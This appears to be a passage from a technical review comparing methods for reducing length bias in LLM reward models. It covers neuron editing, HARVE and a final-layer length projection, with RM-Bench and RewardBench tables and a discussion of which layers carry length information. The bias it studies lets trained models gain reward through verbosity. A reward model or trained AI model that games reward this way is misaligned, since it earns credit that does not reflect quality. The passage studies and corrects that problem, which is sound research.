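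The selection rule has two weaknesses. A neuron can correlate with length without affecting the reward. The correlation also pools responses to different prompts, as the calibration curve did, so a neuron that responds to programming questions could be selected just because answers to those questions are long.

### Small changes in length reliance

Shinoda and colleagues compared their method with a fixed length penalty and with Huang and colleagues' score calibration. On RM-Bench, the difference between Easy and Hard accuracy roughly measures how much a reward model favours elaborate responses. The Normal condition compares responses in similar styles.

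| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2B, uncorrected | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | +41.0 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B, neurons fixed | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 | +38.6 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B, length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | +32.8 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B, score calibration | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | +2.6 |
| FsfairX, uncorrected | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | +38.6 |
| FsfairX, neurons fixed | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | +39.9 |
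| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | +22.8 |
| FsfairX, score calibration | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | −20.4 |

A successful correction should lower accuracy on Easy pairs somewhat, because an uncorrected model gets them right partly by favouring the more elaborate response. Shinoda and colleagues stress that fixing the neurons avoids this loss, unlike the other corrections, but it did so mainly because it changed little. For GRM-Gemma-2B, score calibration nearly closed the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy, while lowering accuracy on Normal pairs by 1.3 points. For FsfairX, it overcorrected so much that the model favoured plain responses, scoring 80.1% on Hard pairs but only 59.6% on Easy ones. High accuracy on Hard pairs is therefore not enough to show that HARVE works.

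The RewardBench results are similar. FsfairX was right on 95.1% of pairs whose better response was longer but only 77.9% of pairs whose better response was shorter. Fixing the neurons raised accuracy on the second group to 78.0%, a gain of one pair out of the roughly 1,210 implied by the published percentages. Score calibration raised it to 86.0% but lowered accuracy on the first group by 1.7 points.

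Shinoda and colleagues also ran a test using the training set-up of Huang and colleagues, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B as the language models. Fixing the neurons reduced the share of prompts where GRM-Gemma-2B preferred the longer response from 54.9% to 51.7%. The share for FsfairX barely changed, from 63.2% to 63.4%.

All three corrections raised the trained language models' average length-controlled win rate: the neuron method by 2.2 points, score calibration by 3.5 and the length penalty by 5.4. Only the neuron method also raised the average ordinary win rate, by 1.4 points. Score calibration lowered it by 2.9 and the length penalty by 5.3. The neuron method barely changed response lengths, so a weaker length bias can't explain much of its improvement.

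Random variation between training runs may explain part of it. With Llama-3 and FsfairX, the length-controlled win rate was 37.8% without the correction and 39.5% with it. Leaving out either the 1,000 length neurons or the 100 neurons for exclamation marks lowered it to 37.1%, so the drop may not show that the length neurons in particular matter.

The experiment also gives a reason not to choose a reward model by benchmark scores alone. *RM-Bench* reports that reward models' scores on its benchmark correlate strongly with the performance of language models trained with them. Shinoda and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter reward model had the highest overall scores on both RewardBench and RM-Bench, yet it often produced worse-aligned language models than smaller reward models with a correction. The experiment covered only three reward models, so this result is an exception to the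 reported correlation but does not refute it.

### Early layers and the final layer

Shinoda and colleagues found that the neurons most strongly correlated with surface features were mostly in the early layers of both reward models. For length, most were in the query projections, which compute the vectors a token uses to gather information from the text before it. They conclude that reward models capture these features through shallow processing. This conclusion is compatible with using a projection that acts only on the final hidden state.

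Individual neurons can reveal little about what a whole layer represents. Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons, each with a correlation of 0.05 with length, and their noise is independent. None would stand out in a ranking, but their sum would have a correlation of 0.95 with length. Early layers might represent length in a few specialized neurons, while the final layer might spread it over thousands. Ranking neurons by their correlation with length would then pick out the early layers, even though a linear classifier could separate long from short answers in the final layer, as it did almost perfectly in the four newer models of Fein and colleagues.

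Studies of language models that generate text also find length information at different depths, partly because they measure different things. *LARFT* (2026) predicted the length of a response from hidden states at its first and last tokens. Even shallow layers contained length information at the last token, where the text is complete, but it emerged around layer 10 at the first token, where the model could only be planning a length. *How Much is Left?* (2026) predicted the number of tokens remaining in Qwen3-4B's mathematics answers. The error fell through the middle layers and levelled off in the upper third, and a probe that used all layers outperformed every probe that used one layer.

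*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared steps from responses under 1,000 tokens with steps from responses over 8,000, and found the clearest separation in the middle and late layers of a small reasoning model. The two groups probably also differ in problem difficulty and kind of reasoning. A reward model scores a finished response and doesn't need to plan its length, so the last-token result in *LARFT* is the closest match to a reward model, and it agrees with Shinoda and colleagues.

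The best place to remove length information isn't necessarily the layer where it first appears. A correction to the final hidden state removes length information that arose in any layer, to the extent that it lies along the probe direction. An early correction can miss length information carried by other neurons, and later layers may gather it again from earlier tokens. Correcting early can also disrupt legitimate computations that use length.

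Some direct evidence suggests that editing length neurons has uneven effects. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) scaled the units most closely related to length while language models generated text. Without fine-tuning, this changed the output length in models with standard multi-head attention but was not effective in models with grouped-query attention, a variant that uses less memory. Both reward models that Shinoda and colleagues edited come from families that use grouped-query attention, which may help explain the small effects. To settle the matter, researchers could remove length from the same reward model at several depths and compare how it chooses between responses to the same prompt.

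### Comparing the three interventions

| | Length projection | HARVE | Neuron intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it acts | Final hidden state, or equivalently a linear head | Reward head | Selected neurons, mostly in early layers |
| Data for finding what to edit | Long and short answers | Good and flawed responses, sorted by type of flaw | Responses with automatically measured features |
| Tuning for each reward model | None for length | Strength α and choice of flaws | Number of neurons for each of five features |
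| Tests of length reliance | Padded mathematics answers, within-prompt correlation, best-of-64 selection | RM-Bench Hard only | RewardBench pairs split by length, RM-Bench, length of preferred responses |

The projection has the most relevant evidence for a developer concerned mainly with length, because Fein and colleagues measured length reliance among responses to the same prompt and then used the corrected model to select responses. HARVE suits flaws for which a developer can write matched examples, but Liu, Bo and colleagues did not test the edited models in best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning. The neuron method has been tested in language model training, but it left FsfairX's reliance on length almost unchanged.

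No reward model has undergone all three interventions. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B is the only one that has undergone both HARVE and the projection, and it retained the most length information after one direction was removed. It would therefore be a good model for testing whether removing several length directions works better than removing one. HARVE's results on it don't answer this, because all of HARVE's directions came from legal flaws.
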